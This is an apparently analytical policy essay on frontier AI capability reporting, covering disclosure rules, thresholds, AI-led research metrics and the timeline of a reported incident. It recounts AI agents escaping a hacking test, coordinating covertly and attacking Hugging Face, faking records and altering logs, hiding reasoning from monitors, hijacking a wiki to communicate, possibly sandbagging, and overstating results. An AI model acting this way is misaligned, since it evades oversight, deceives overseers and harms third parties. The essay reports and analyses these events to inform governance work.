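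Nobody can say exactly when it will be too late to act. Before training a model, developers cannot be sure what it will be able to do, and they lack a good test of whether it could set off dangerous progress by itself. Barnett concludes that governments should now require reports on capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and protect employees who raise concerns. Resident inspectors, like those at nuclear plants, are another option.

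The difficulty of proving deletion matters most for agreements between rival states. A government dealing with a company on its own territory could still benefit from halting a finished model, securing the known copies and keeping the company from using it. Barnett's argument is stronger as a case for early reporting. But Barnett also accepts that test scores are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, which is a weakness in capability notices. If developers can't predict when a model will cross the threshold, officials will need regular reports throughout training as well as a notice when someone thinks a model is close.

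Legislatures are also slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that California passed SB 53 almost three years after ChatGPT launched, and the law requires only transparency. The article criticised Amodei for wanting to start with transparency and add binding rules once the evidence was clearer. By June 2026, Amodei had concluded that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation.

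### Overreach, silence and capture

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei makes the same comparison with cars, aircraft and medicines. The comparison shows that an industry can survive regulation, but regulators in those fields have established tests of whether a product is safe. An official deciding whether to halt a training run would have much less evidence to rely on and could easily stop a harmless one.

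Officials could also use the power to punish a company they dislike. Quartz reports that the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused some military uses of its models. ARI proposes a time limit and court review to address this concern, and the whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. These limits would shorten a bad order and leave a record of who issued it, though they would not prevent one.

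A power to halt could also discourage reporting, because a developer that expects a notice to trigger a shutdown has a reason to run fewer tests or describe the results cautiously. Moran's bill is meant to avoid this by barring the government from using reports to regulate the company, but a law that joins notice to a halt could not offer the same protection. ARI would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, though the disclosure could still lead to a costly delay. A law that includes a power to halt therefore needs inspectors or embedded evaluators who can find what a developer leaves out. Short, predictable halts would also give developers less reason to hide anything.

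Others suspect that the largest companies want these rules for their own benefit. An analysis published by Fudan University argues that Anthropic's safety campaign strengthens its market position. When the company suggested in June that the world might need a way to slow AI down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." Anthropic's later decision to delay its own training gave competitors time to catch up, which is some evidence against that view, although sincere advocates can still propose rules that favour them.

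The spending and revenue thresholds would exempt most small companies. But once a start-up grows large enough to compete with the leaders, mandatory tests and audits become what Khan calls a "tollbooth". A waiting period could instead help rivals catch up, if it applied only to models that exceed the best in the industry, because only the leader would have to wait. If it applied whenever a company improved on its own best model, every company would wait and the leader would keep its advantage.

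Large companies could also influence the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the firms it evaluates. Khan replies that the government could hire the experts and get the access it needs to run evaluations itself, and that officials should consult the public before changing binding rules. ARI would start with government examiners. If private evaluators later did some of the work, developers would pay them through a fund the regulator controls, and no evaluator could depend too heavily on one developer for its income. The government would still decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

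## Objections to private notice: public disclosure and government misuse

Under most proposals for capability notices, developers would tell officials about a dangerous model first and the public later, if at all. Some critics want developers to tell the public at the same time. Others fear that a government would misuse exclusive knowledge of a powerful model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who drafted much of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, has made both arguments.

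### The proposal to tell the public

In October 2024, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first clear proposal for public notice about unreleased models. They had disagreed over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, and wrote down what they could agree on. Their article, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), proposes telling the public as soon as a developer observes a major new capability, as measured by the developer's own safety plan. The developer would disclose the capability but not how it achieved it. The government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, could make the announcement without naming the company.

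Developers would also publish the goals they train their models to follow and a redacted safety case, which is their argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe. The safety case would not need a regulator's approval. Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection.

Public disclosure would let outsiders check the company's conclusions. Officials who receive a confidential notice have few people to ask for a second opinion, because most experts with current information work for the company. METR faced this problem when it studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the Frontier Risk Report, described in its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without human knowledge. A METR researcher writes in Planned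 Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* that for months only a small group at METR could discuss the companies' answers. When the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many points the group had not considered.

Public notice would also give Congress and voters a chance to respond. Kokotajlo and Ball warn that people who don't know what companies are building may support harmful laws or fail to support necessary ones. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, wants companies to disclose a capability soon after they notice it, so that the public has more time to prepare.

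The last reason is the risk of concentrating power in a small group. Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) describes a few dozen people at a company and in the White House deciding which warnings about a superhuman system to take seriously. Nobody else could object if they misjudged it, and even if they judged correctly, they would control a system that could help them seize power. Kokotajlo expects companies to tell the President early, because a President who first heard from a whistleblower might shut the project down. A private notice to the White House would therefore do little to prevent this concentration of power and might even contribute to it.

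### What has become of the proposal

Lawmakers have adopted much of the 2024 proposal except its timing. California protects whistleblowers and makes developers publish safety frameworks, but a developer publishes its report on a model when it releases that model. Anthropic suggested the same timing in its 2025 proposal for transparency rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would come closer to the proposed timing. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, large developers would have to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every quarter. The public could still wait up to three months to learn of a new capability.

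Kokotajlo now wants much more disclosure. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, from the AI Futures Project, which he leads, would open almost all frontier research to the public, including code and experiments, as part of an agreement between the United States and China. Only the model weights, some training data and a few other sensitive items would stay secret. The METR researcher likes the idea but doubts it will happen, because companies would lose very valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead. The researcher expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

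### What employees know and the public does not

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gave the public an unusual look at this gap. More than two dozen sources told Mills, an Axios reporter, that both companies had far more powerful models than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Mills reported that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a false account of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies permanently, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

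An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither disputed that the stronger models exist.

The public already had some idea of what these models could do, since an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it lacked information about how well the companies could control them. Anonymous employees are a poor source for that because readers can't check their fears against test results or tell how many colleagues disagree. The account does show why the timing of disclosure matters, since the companies may never release their strongest models.

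### What disclosure tells attackers and rivals

Public notice also informs people who might misuse the news. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that test results could reveal new methods of attack, and that a developer that learns it is behind may cut back on safety to catch up. The 2024 proposal mostly avoids the first problem, because an attacker who hears only that somebody has a dangerous model learns little and can't use the model. Leaving out the company's name does less to solve the second, because if one of five leading developers makes an anonymous announcement, the other four know that a competitor is ahead.

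*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) mathematically analyses the choice facing a laboratory that has proof its model is dangerous and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders, but a rival knows that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so it may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often than others.

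In Ding's numerical example, one project in five produces a dangerous finding, and 70 per cent of those projects are advanced. The rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced exceeds 60 per cent. Warned defenders cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, or by 2 if the warning is confidential, because it then reaches fewer of them. A faster rival adds 4 points. The first two rows of the table give Ding's results for voluntary reporting with a moderate reward. The last two apply the same formula to a legal duty that every laboratory obeys.

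| Reporting rule | Chance that a public warning speeds up the rival | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 61% | −0.02 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 8% | −0.16 |
| Mandatory and public | 100% | +0.20 |
| Mandatory and confidential | No public warning | −0.40 |

Mandatory public notice does worst because the advanced laboratories can no longer stay silent. A laboratory that issues a warning now has a 70 per cent chance of being advanced, so the rival always speeds up. This result assumes that a faster rival adds more risk than the defenders remove. If public warnings let defenders cut the risk by 5 points instead of 3, mandatory publication would lower the accident probability by 0.20 points.

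These figures illustrate a theory and do not measure how companies behave. Kokotajlo once accepted the argument about rivals but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can whatever they hear. If so, public warnings do almost no harm in Ding's model. There is some evidence against this view. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This suggests that rivals do respond to news, but also that they may hear it without an official announcement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind made more unsafe choices, though the game was short and simplified and the finding came from exploratory analysis.

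### How much redaction and delay would cost

A compromise would be to tell officials at once and publish a shorter account later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes several options for publishing the work of outside evaluators placed inside a company. Under the most closed option, the public learns nothing. A slightly more open one discloses only the purpose and dates of the review. Under a still more open one, evaluators publish a full report after giving the developer a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, but they keep the final say over the text.

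In the earlier example of a model that can help plan a pathogen, the developer reports to the clearinghouse on 10 September and government scientists finish checking on 25 October. Suppose the law also required a public statement 60 days after the report. On 9 November, more than seven weeks before the planned release on 1 January, the public would learn that an unnamed American developer has a model past the developer's own biological threshold, and that officials have confirmed it. Congress could hold hearings, and a university laboratory could review its security. A would-be attacker would learn that such a model is possible, but not how to build one.

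This keeps most of the benefit for voters and legislators, who need to know that a danger exists more than they need the technical details, but much less of the benefit for scientists. The METR researcher explains that evaluators had to justify each question to the companies in advance, so they could ask about known worries but were unlikely to find unexpected ones. A friend compared it to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Giving more outside experts confidential access would help, though the government or the company would choose them.

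### Would a duty to report discourage testing?

The first objection to official notice is that companies will avoid learning anything they would have to report. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show how this can happen with consumer products. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that tests its product can advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Mandatory disclosure requires it to reveal both, which makes testing less valuable to the company, so fewer companies test. Because the public then learns more of what companies know but companies learn less, either rule can be better for society.

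Suppose an AI developer is considering a test that has a 30 per cent chance of a bad result. A reassuring result would bring $10 million in sales, while a bad one would cost $30 million in delays if officials found out. If the developer can keep a bad result secret, the test is worth 0.7 × $10 million, or $7 million on average. If it must report the result, it also faces an expected cost of 0.3 × $30 million, or $9 million, which leaves an average loss of $2 million. The developer would then not run the test even if it were free.

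The best reply is to require tests as well as reports. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be better if the government could perfectly control what companies investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test how their products resist a flame but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI developer given a fixed list of tests could likewise skip an unlisted test, even the one most likely to reveal something new. But developers also have other reasons to test, such as finding out what they can sell.

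Polinsky and Shavell's result is theoretical and concerns products and customers, so it doesn't estimate how much testing AI developers would drop. It is also a stronger objection to public notice than to confidential notice, because publicity makes a bad result more damaging to the developer. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* admits that full openness could discourage research that makes a company look bad, such as tests of whether its models misbehave.

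### A target for spies

A clearinghouse would hold reports from every major developer, so a foreign intelligence service could learn from one break-in which companies have the most dangerous models and how well they guard them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists the theft of model weights or technical secrets among the most common events in its games. This is evidence of what players expect in a race between developers, but it does not show that a government database would make theft more likely.

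Kokotajlo replies that China will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, stayed hidden from Congress but not from Soviet spies. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* guesses that about 47 per cent of new algorithms would leak if researchers worked inside a secure boundary and published redacted reports, and that 14 per cent would leak even if researchers could not leave or communicate with the outside. Its authors, who say they are not security experts, call these estimates very rough.

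If spies can already steal information from the companies, giving governments a copy of it adds less risk than it seems to. But a single file comparing all the companies would create a new risk, because it would help spies choose a target. This is a reason to leave training methods out of reports, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

### Seizure, military use and a race between states

A notice that one company is far ahead might tempt officials to take control of its model, use it for military purposes or race against other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials who fear falling behind a rival might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI. It adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. The evidence for the paper's prediction about how officials would reason is indirect, such as the Trump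 administration's habit of citing competition as a reason not to regulate.

In June 2026, Ball criticised the executive order's testing programme on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He worried that intelligence agencies would test models the public doesn't know about, against standards nobody can disclose. He thinks a few officials with little knowledge of AI will make worse decisions than a society in which many people can respond to each new capability. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which has an interest in limiting government control, but he had already warned in the 2024 article about knowledge that only officials hold. In August, the White House decided to keep its testing framework private, which fits his concern.

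Ball accepts that the government could take over computing power using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. He thinks it won't, because it depends on the companies and businesses across the economy would object if they lost access to AI. The prospect of such objections offers less protection for a model nobody outside the company has used, since no bank or university would notice its loss.

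Another reply is that keeping officials uninformed would leave the same power with a company's executives, whom nobody elected. Officials could also learn of a large lead through spies, the press or their own contracts. Wider notice seems a better safeguard than no notice. Moran's bill would inform congressional leaders of imminent dangers, so the President's staff would not be the only officials who knew.

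### Punishing the company that reports

A developer that reports a dangerous model gives officials a reason to restrict it, and they might use that reason against a company they dislike. This fear has better evidence than the others. The War Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and by June 2026 the dispute had reached a federal appeals court. Ball, who had worked in the same administration, said he would have resigned over it. But that dispute began over military uses of Anthropic's models, not over a danger the company had reported. The June export-control directive, which AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* protested, may be a closer case.

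The record is also mixed, since Ball notes that other agencies kept using Anthropic's models. He cites press reports that the NSA kept its contract and respected the company's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The usual answer to fears of government retaliation is legal immunity, as in Moran's bill. But the bill lets agencies act to prevent a national security risk, so officials could describe a punishment as preventing one. Publicity might protect companies better. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* points out that when a company complains of unfair treatment, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator is biased or doing its job. If courts and the public could see the report and the test results, they would have some basis for deciding. A company that fears retaliation therefore has a reason to want at least part of its notice published.

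### Small and open-source developers

Reporting requires staff and legal advice, which take up a larger share of a small company's budget. A threshold based on computing power could cover more and more small companies as chips become cheaper. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying the rules to companies instead of models, for example to those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. They expect this to cover five to ten American companies. This approach would also avoid disputes over how to count computing power, such as whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

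Congress has partly followed this approach. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early version of the FRONTIER Act that placed its main safety duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill keeps the heaviest duties for large companies but requires all developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The objection therefore has some merit against that bill, though the cost to a small company would depend on how detailed the reports must be.

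If the rules cover only large companies, a small developer could use a cheap new technique to build a dangerous model without having to notify anyone. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best while frontier models remain expensive to train.

Developers that publish their weights can report what they find before publication, but afterwards anyone can retrain the model and give it abilities the original lacked. Requiring the original developer to report every such change would be unreasonable, since it may not know who has the model. A rule could instead require thorough testing before publication, including attempts to retrain the model for dangerous tasks, and let outsiders report later discoveries to the clearinghouse.

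## Whether developers would recognise a threshold and report it in time

Before a company can tell officials or the public that a model has crossed a threshold, someone inside it has to notice. In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw AI agents breaking their limits, but the company did not tell the public for eight weeks. For most of that time, the company did not understand what it was seeing.

### Why a crossing is easy to miss

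Companies usually describe their thresholds in words without specifying which test results would meet them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) found that Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would put a model in its next safety class, although it expected to build such a model within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would require it to act.

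Loose wording also lets a company dispute afterwards whether its model crossed a threshold. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without following its own safety plan. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who complained that "it looks like OpenAI is saying that the criteria was ambiguous".

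Even with a precise threshold, a test can understate what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5 per cent of the time, testers who run the task 20 times have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no success, and they would need about 60 runs to cut that chance below 5 per cent. Tests of one agent at a time also miss what a group can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and that 700 joined the attack.

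A model can also become more capable after its last formal test. In the earlier example, three Claude Sonnet models gained ability in later training with almost no change in pretraining loss, and better tools and instructions can improve a model without any further training. For this reason, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for each test, one for agents with a basic set-up and one for agents with optimised tools and prompts. A model could therefore cross a threshold when an engineer connects it to a better tool, even if no test is scheduled.

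The last difficulty is that a model may behave differently when tested. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during a hacking test. Its technical report on the incident states that such attempts could become more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The set-up caused this difference, so it does not show that the model was hiding its abilities on purpose.

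However, there is some evidence that agents have deliberately concealed their actions. Outside investigators found that agents in the July incident had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs, according to a letter to OpenAI from Casar (2026), a member of Congress. An agent that can do this might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, and a threshold based on test scores would then fail unnoticed.

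### Measuring AI that does AI research

The threshold for automated AI research matters most for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Companies and outside groups measured progress towards this threshold in several ways in 2026, and their results are hard to compare.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any bias in those ratings affects the result.

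The formula used earlier for a model that takes over research gives a limit on how much a 26 per cent share could speed up the whole. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the work would go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to lead at least half of the work to double the pace. Yet AP reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The 26 per cent figure and METR's estimate can both be right, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and the company has more computing power than it did.

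Whether research has doubled in speed depends on whether it is compared with research a year ago or with research done without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the second comparison in its August Risk Report and judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

Estimates differ on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR attributed 80 per cent of it to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46 per cent, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. To double the pace, the company must also double its computing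 power.

This matters for Anthropic's research threshold, which requires the pace of research to double. If AI's share means its share of the extra speed, AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast by METR's figure and less than 1.5 times as fast by Tadepalli's. Neither reaches the threshold, but 1.8 is close enough that a careful company should warn officials. Part of the dispute is about definitions, since Tadepalli expects a company to buy more computing power because AI has made its researchers more productive. A reporting rule would have to specify whether the speedup from that extra computing power counts as AI's contribution.

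Outsiders can't settle this question with what Anthropic has released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The company may have changed its mind, or its chief may have been using a looser standard than its researchers.

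In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a reason for companies to be cautious about letting AI judge whether AI has crossed a threshold.

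Epoch's result is compatible with Anthropic's 26 per cent, because leading routine projects is easier than inventing a method. An internal Anthropic experiment tested whether Claude could choose the next step at a difficult point in a real research project, a skill somewhere between the two in difficulty. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

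### Which figure could trigger a report

The share of code that AI writes would be a poor trigger for notification. Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's merged code in May, three months before it led about a quarter of the research. DeepMind's figures show that AI can write most of a company's code without obviously affecting the company's progress.

Pretraining loss is easier to measure consistently, but it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's larger concern is AI improving itself "without human oversight", and loss does not measure oversight.

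Outsiders can run an invention test like Epoch's in the same way on every company's models, but the test quickly becomes less informative. When Epoch tested two newer models, both had already been exposed to the human method, so their higher scores were weaker evidence of an ability to invent. Testers would need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries, which the companies themselves are most likely to have.

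The speed of research is the indicator closest to the actual danger, but a company can measure a speed-up only after it has happened, and then has to work out how much of it came from AI.

The share of research that AI leads looks like the best early trigger, because a company can calculate it every month and it rises before research as a whole doubles in speed. A rule might set the danger threshold at half, the minimum for a doubling in the simple calculation above, and require a report at a quarter. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to report in August. Its share has risen by an average of about four percentage points a month since February. At that rate, officials would have another six months before it reached half, or three months if the rate doubled.

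The threshold of a quarter is partly arbitrary, and a company could stay below it by defining "led" narrowly. Outside evaluators could limit this by rating a random sample of tasks. Anthropic has said it will place such evaluators inside the company to monitor such figures. It also proposes publishing how well people oversee AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Both would be useful in the same report, since the first addresses Kaplan's concern about oversight and the second would help settle the argument between METR and Tadepalli.

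### Reporting before the danger line

A report at a quarter is one example of a more general remedy, requiring notice of an earlier and less dangerous ability. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) sets out a system for this that starts from "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model must have before it can have the dangerous one. The paper compares them to the skills a thief needs to rob a vault. The thief must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires good hand-eye coordination.

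Developers would agree on these skills and arrange them in zones leading up to a "red line", the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable without adequate safeguards. In Pistillo and Stix's example, the red line is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the first zone, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Later, it can reason that people oversee it and that its goals differ from theirs, and then it can lie about its abilities. In the last zone, it can cheat on tests without anyone noticing.

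Pistillo and Stix propose that a developer report each skill to an AI safety institute as soon as an internal test finds it. Institutes would guard the reports more closely as a model moved towards the red line, classifying them if necessary. They would share the reports with institutes in other countries that had adequate security. Pistillo and Stix consider even the EU's two-week limit too slow for officials to respond well. As an example of how late the public could hear, they note that OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 but did not publish its system card until 8 August.

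For AI research, the zones might start with reproducing a published result and running an experiment that a person designed, then move to choosing the next experiment, inventing a method, and finally directing a whole programme. The 2026 results would put the leading models somewhere in the middle, since they often choose a sensible next step but did badly on Epoch's invention test. Reporting that position would be more informative than saying only that they have not crossed the threshold.

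The main weakness is the assumption that a model has to acquire skills in the order a person would. A model might automate research by quickly trying thousands of mediocre ideas, without learning to choose ideas well. Many early skills are also so general that every new model has them, and officials would learn nothing from reports of them.

Hastings-Woodhouse makes a related argument about a hypothetical government-run project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. The threshold for reporting an ability should be well below the one for pausing development, and officials should set it very conservatively while tests are unreliable. Staff would also report on a regular schedule and whenever "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms, had grown by a set multiple. For their own testing, company policies in 2025 used multiples of two at OpenAI,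 four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. Combining the ability, schedule and compute triggers would catch some models that any one of them missed.

Lower thresholds produce more false alarms. Suppose developers test 100 versions of their models in a year, of which four are dangerous, 16 are close to dangerous and 80 are well short of it. If the reporting threshold is set at the point where models become dangerous, the test triggers reports for 70 per cent of the dangerous versions, 15 per cent of the close ones and 1 per cent of the rest. A lower threshold raises these rates to 95, 70 and 10 per cent.

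| | Line at the danger threshold | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on dangerous models | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Reports on models close to dangerous | 2.4 | 11.2 |
| Reports on models well short of dangerous | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Total reports | 6.0 | 23.0 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The lower line catches one more dangerous model a year but also produces 16 more reports on models that are not dangerous. About nine of those 16 models are close to dangerous, so officials would probably want to hear about them anyway. The other seven reports are a waste of time. If a team of government scientists took 45 days to check each report, as in the earlier biological example, one team could handle all the reports under the higher line, but the lower line would require three teams.

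Setting a lower threshold for reporting would create extra work, but this seems justified for a danger that could kill thousands of people, provided that officials do not start ignoring reports. Developers could avoid most of the extra work by sending a one-page form for a precursor capability and a full report only when a model came close to the danger threshold. They would also have less reason to avoid testing, because filing a report would no longer mean admitting that the model is dangerous.

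### From the first signs to the notices

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of how long recognition and reporting take. It is only an indirect test of capability notices, because it was an incident and not just the discovery of a new ability. But staff had to notice something unexpected, judge how serious it was and decide whom to tell, as they would before sending a capability notice. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

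| Date in 2026 | Event or decision |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another on an internal system |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; at about this time, an internal team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | Responders investigate a system failure, find a serious compromise and take the system offline |
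| 6 July | OpenAI tells the maker of the affected software about the flaw |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate; staff see no link to Hugging Face at first |
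| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link and the public a day later. But 55 days had passed since agents first reached the internet, and nine since the break-in began. The company had two clear chances to stop the tests. On 27 June, staff decided they did not need to. On 5 July, they repaired the system and restarted the tests two days later, because the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, quotes the company's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

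OpenAI's quick disclosure in July is weaker evidence of willingness to report than it looks. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already made the attack public and gone to law enforcement. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found traces of OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI might well have been identified within days if it had said nothing. The May activity was a better test because no outsider had linked it to the company, and OpenAI did not disclose it at the time.

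Notifying officials is the least documented step. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before it told the public, according to an anonymous source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). Rozen reported that a White House official told Reuters on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, had been briefed. The FBI would not tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had contacted federal authorities. Casar later asked OpenAI directly, and complained that its written reply of 31 August named no agency.

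Casar also asked what level OpenAI had assigned the models under its own safety framework, when, and who had made the decision. If the models had met the threshold, a capability notice would have put those answers on file before the tests began. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule tied to release would not have covered it.

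The law did little to speed up reporting. A California official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks it is far from clear whether the attack would count under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI, which once fought California's law, has since asked the state to toughen it, according to The Next Web.

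OpenAI filed an incident report in Europe about a separate case from the spring, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the European Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has argued that the industry lacks an established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

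Under OpenAI's new procedures, a monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. In severe cases, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate with hindsight, but a day would have been enough time to stop the tests. The new protocol also specifies who decides whether to notify affected parties, though the published outline sets no deadline for telling a government.

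A faster reporting channel helps only once someone recognises the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel for AI would have saved OpenAI a few hours in July, but OpenAI had already lost weeks by then.

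Anthropic was slow to detect a much smaller incident. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did no obvious harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In both cases, a leading developer disclosed the incident about two months after the first sign, though two cases can't establish a typical delay. A legal deadline of three or seven days that starts only when the company understands what has happened would have made little difference in either case.

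In a more encouraging case in August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). This shows that a developer can recognise a capability threshold before release and disclose it even when that slows its own work. But the announcement came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny and looking hard for this ability. A developer whose model could automate research would have no such break-in to alert it.

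### Whistleblowers as a second channel

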